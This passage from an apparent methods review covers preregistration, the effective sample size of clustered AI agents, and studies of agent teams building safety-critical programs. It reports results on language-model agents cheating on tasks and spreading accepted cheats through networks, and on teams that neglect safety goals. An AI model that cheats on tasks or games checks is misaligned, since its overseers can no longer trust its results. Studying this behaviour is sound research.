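Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need it because researchers can run another version in seconds, for pennies, without any sign of it appearing in the published paper. Vaccaro demonstrated the danger with anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the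 results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. By reporting only a few of them, a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion.

Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, number of agents, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code. Keeping to such a plan rules out stopping as soon as the result looks good, or switching to whichever outcome works. Readers can't yet check whether Vaid kept to the plans, because they are in the project's repository and will be released only with the published article. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that all but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure.

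A plan also leaves out the work done before it was written. Vaid's count excludes pilot sessions, and Vaccaro proposes a template for reporting how many prompts and models researchers tried during piloting. The most striking number in Vaid's study, an odds ratio of 119 for seeing an accepted cheat, comes from a pooled analysis that Vaid planned after the experiments ended. Vaid calls the tests within each experiment the confirmatory ones.

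Preregistration can't fix a poor analysis either. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that strict adherence can lock researchers into a faulty plan. If a plan treats agents in the same network as independent, the confidence intervals will be too narrow even if the researcher follows it exactly.

### How many observations are there?

Vaid's total of 20,111 observations counts each agent once per round. The 12 networks supply 9,167 of these, nearly half, from 2,292 agents. In the experiments with planted records, each agent worked separately, so 84 agents give fairly close to 84 independent observations of how the model behaves on the 14 problems they shared. In a network, agents read their neighbours' code, so their observations are less independent.

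*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. If the treatment is a policy for a whole network, the unit is the network, and counting its agents separately is a mistake called pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46 per cent of them.

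The size of the error depends on how alike the members of a group are. The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, as *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* explains. It is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group is identical. With n agents in groups of m,

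effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

The denominator is the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the same formula and a typical range of 0 to 0.20 for r.

With 20 groups of 256 agents (5,120 in all) and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so the agents give only about as much information as 5,120 / 13.75 ≈ 372 independent ones. The table shows how the margin of error changes with r if 30 per cent of the agents cheat.

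| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,120 | ±1.3 points |
| 0.01 | 3.55 | 1,442 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.05 | 13.75 | 372 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.20 | 52 | 98 | ±9.1 points |
| 1 | 256 | 20 | ±20 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, nearly doubles the margin. Making the groups larger hardly helps, but doubling the number of groups doubles the effective sample size. At r = 0.05, 20 groups are worth at most 20 / 0.05 = 400 independent agents, even if each group has a million members.

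Suppose ten of the groups have a safety rule and a cheating rate of 27 per cent, while ten have no rule and a rate of 33 per cent. If we treat agents as independent, the estimated reduction is 6 percentage points, with an interval of 3.5 to 8.5, which looks conclusive. With r = 0.05, the interval widens to about −3 to 15, so the rule may have no effect.

Researchers seldom know r, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of it. The safe approach is to calculate one average per run and compare those averages, as with the paired runs in the persona experiments. Each run's average already includes any effects the agents had on one another, so nobody has to guess how strong the dependence was. The runs must still be independent of each other, and they represent only the conditions they share, so eight networks working on the same faulty test provide little evidence about other tests.

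Vaid's tests group agents by problem but not by network. In the final round on the first problem, 30 per cent of agents cheated when the honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. The counts imply four networks on each side. If the agents were independent, the 18-point difference would have an interval of 14 to 22 points. At r = 0.05 the interval is 5 to 31, and at r = 0.20 it is −7 to 43. Contagion tends to raise r, since one early cheat can set off many more in the same network. The benefit of warnings is still believable, mainly because it also appeared in separate experiments with planted records.

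Vaid also found more cheating in networks with random links than in clustered ones (34 against 26 per cent), but acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such a difference. The comparison probably used two networks of each kind. If so, no result could have given a run-level p-value below 1/3.

### Thirty rounds of conversation

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of a model remain interchangeable after they have talked to each other. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same prompt and settings. The only initial difference was a private brief on how to divide a budget, which came in two versions, each given to half the agents. The agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with others who had the same brief.

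Every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, at the start and again at the end. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured drift by adding up the absolute changes in those scores. Some agents had no conversations between the two questionnaires. Others reasoned about the budget alone in writing, using as many model calls as the agents that held conversations.

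| Between the questionnaires | Runs per scenario | Drift, community grant | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Talking | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Agents' answers drift even when the agents do nothing between questionnaires, because the model samples its answers at random. When the researchers repeated the questions at temperature zero, this background drift disappeared, but the effect of conversation, about 0.18 points per trait, remained. With so few runs, the effect is convincing only because it is large compared with the scatter between runs. In the grant scenario, answers drifted more in every run with conversation than in any run where the agents did nothing.

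About three quarters of the effect still appears when an agent writes alone, so most of it doesn't require a partner. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone is 0.23 in one scenario (interval −0.03 to 0.48) and 0.20 in the other (−0.10 to 0.51). Based on how much the run averages vary, an experiment would need roughly 20 runs per condition in the first scenario and 50 in the second to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting differences of that size.

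The title's claim about independence goes further than these results support. The average can shift without agents becoming dependent on each other. If talking made every agent in every run slightly more anxious, the average would move, but agents in the same run would be no more alike than agents in different runs. The intraclass correlation measures dependence directly, and in the talking condition it was −0.08 and 0.03. The highest value, 0.13, came from agents who had not talked.

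These estimates are too imprecise to show that the agents were independent, either. With eight runs of eight agents, the usual interval around 0.03 extends to about 0.36, and at that value the 64 agents would provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right to recommend treating each population as a single observation, even though their data don't show that conversation made agents in the same population more alike.

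Their paper also shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In a check with part of the agents' memory system switched off, they compared three runs with conversation and three without. Treating each agent as a data point gave a p-value of about 0.00000006, which exaggerates the evidence. Treating each run as a data point gave 0.10, the lowest possible value with three runs per group. A huge effect and a moderate one could both produce that value, so only more runs would help.

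### A safety lead for the team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested rules about who is responsible for what. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program is supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less, but it can't do both. Treatment costs 4,000 dollars and discharge 500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 have sepsis. The safety score is the share of cases caught, so it mostly reflects which goal the team gives up.

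With the three models that showed the largest gaps, teams scored 35 to 59 points lower than a single agent doing the whole job. With the other two, the gap was 5 points or less. The researchers then tried several remedies, including a safety lead and a safety document. A *safety lead* is a programmer whom the manager makes responsible for the whole system and allows to change anyone's code. In a *safety document*, the manager states the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in points, for the sepsis task and for a second task in which agents build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation.

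| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead alone closed the gap in the sepsis task but made almost no difference to the news recommender (the 1.5-point change could easily be due to chance). The combination was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help in either task.

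Srinivasan and colleagues rightly count each run as one observation, even when a team of nine agents works on it, because each run produces one finished program and one score. They made about 30 runs for each model and arrangement, and the sepsis figures in the table are based on 1,054 runs. The averages for these models are therefore fairly precise, but they aren't evidence of what another model would do. The effect of the safety lead varied widely between models, raising the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview and lowering it by 1 point with Opus 4.1. A claim about models in general would rest on a sample of five models from one company.

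The researchers think teams do worse because each agent leaves problems to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these behaviours removed 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent in the news task. The researchers assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so, as they acknowledge, the 84 per cent is a correlation. Sonnet also had each run's final score before it read the transcripts. It had to support every judgement with a quotation, but seeing that a program had missed most cases could still have affected what it looked for. Vaid's readers, also language models, were not told which condition a submission came from.

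Choosing the right unit is not enough if many of the units are missing, as happened in a third task, writing consulting proposals for sometimes unethical clients. The researchers excluded runs without a scored proposal, which removed 124 of the 150 runs by single agents whose prompts put business first. If some of these agents wrote nothing because they objected to the request, the analysis dropped the most ethical outcomes and made single agents look worse than they were. Recording refusals as a separate outcome would avoid this.
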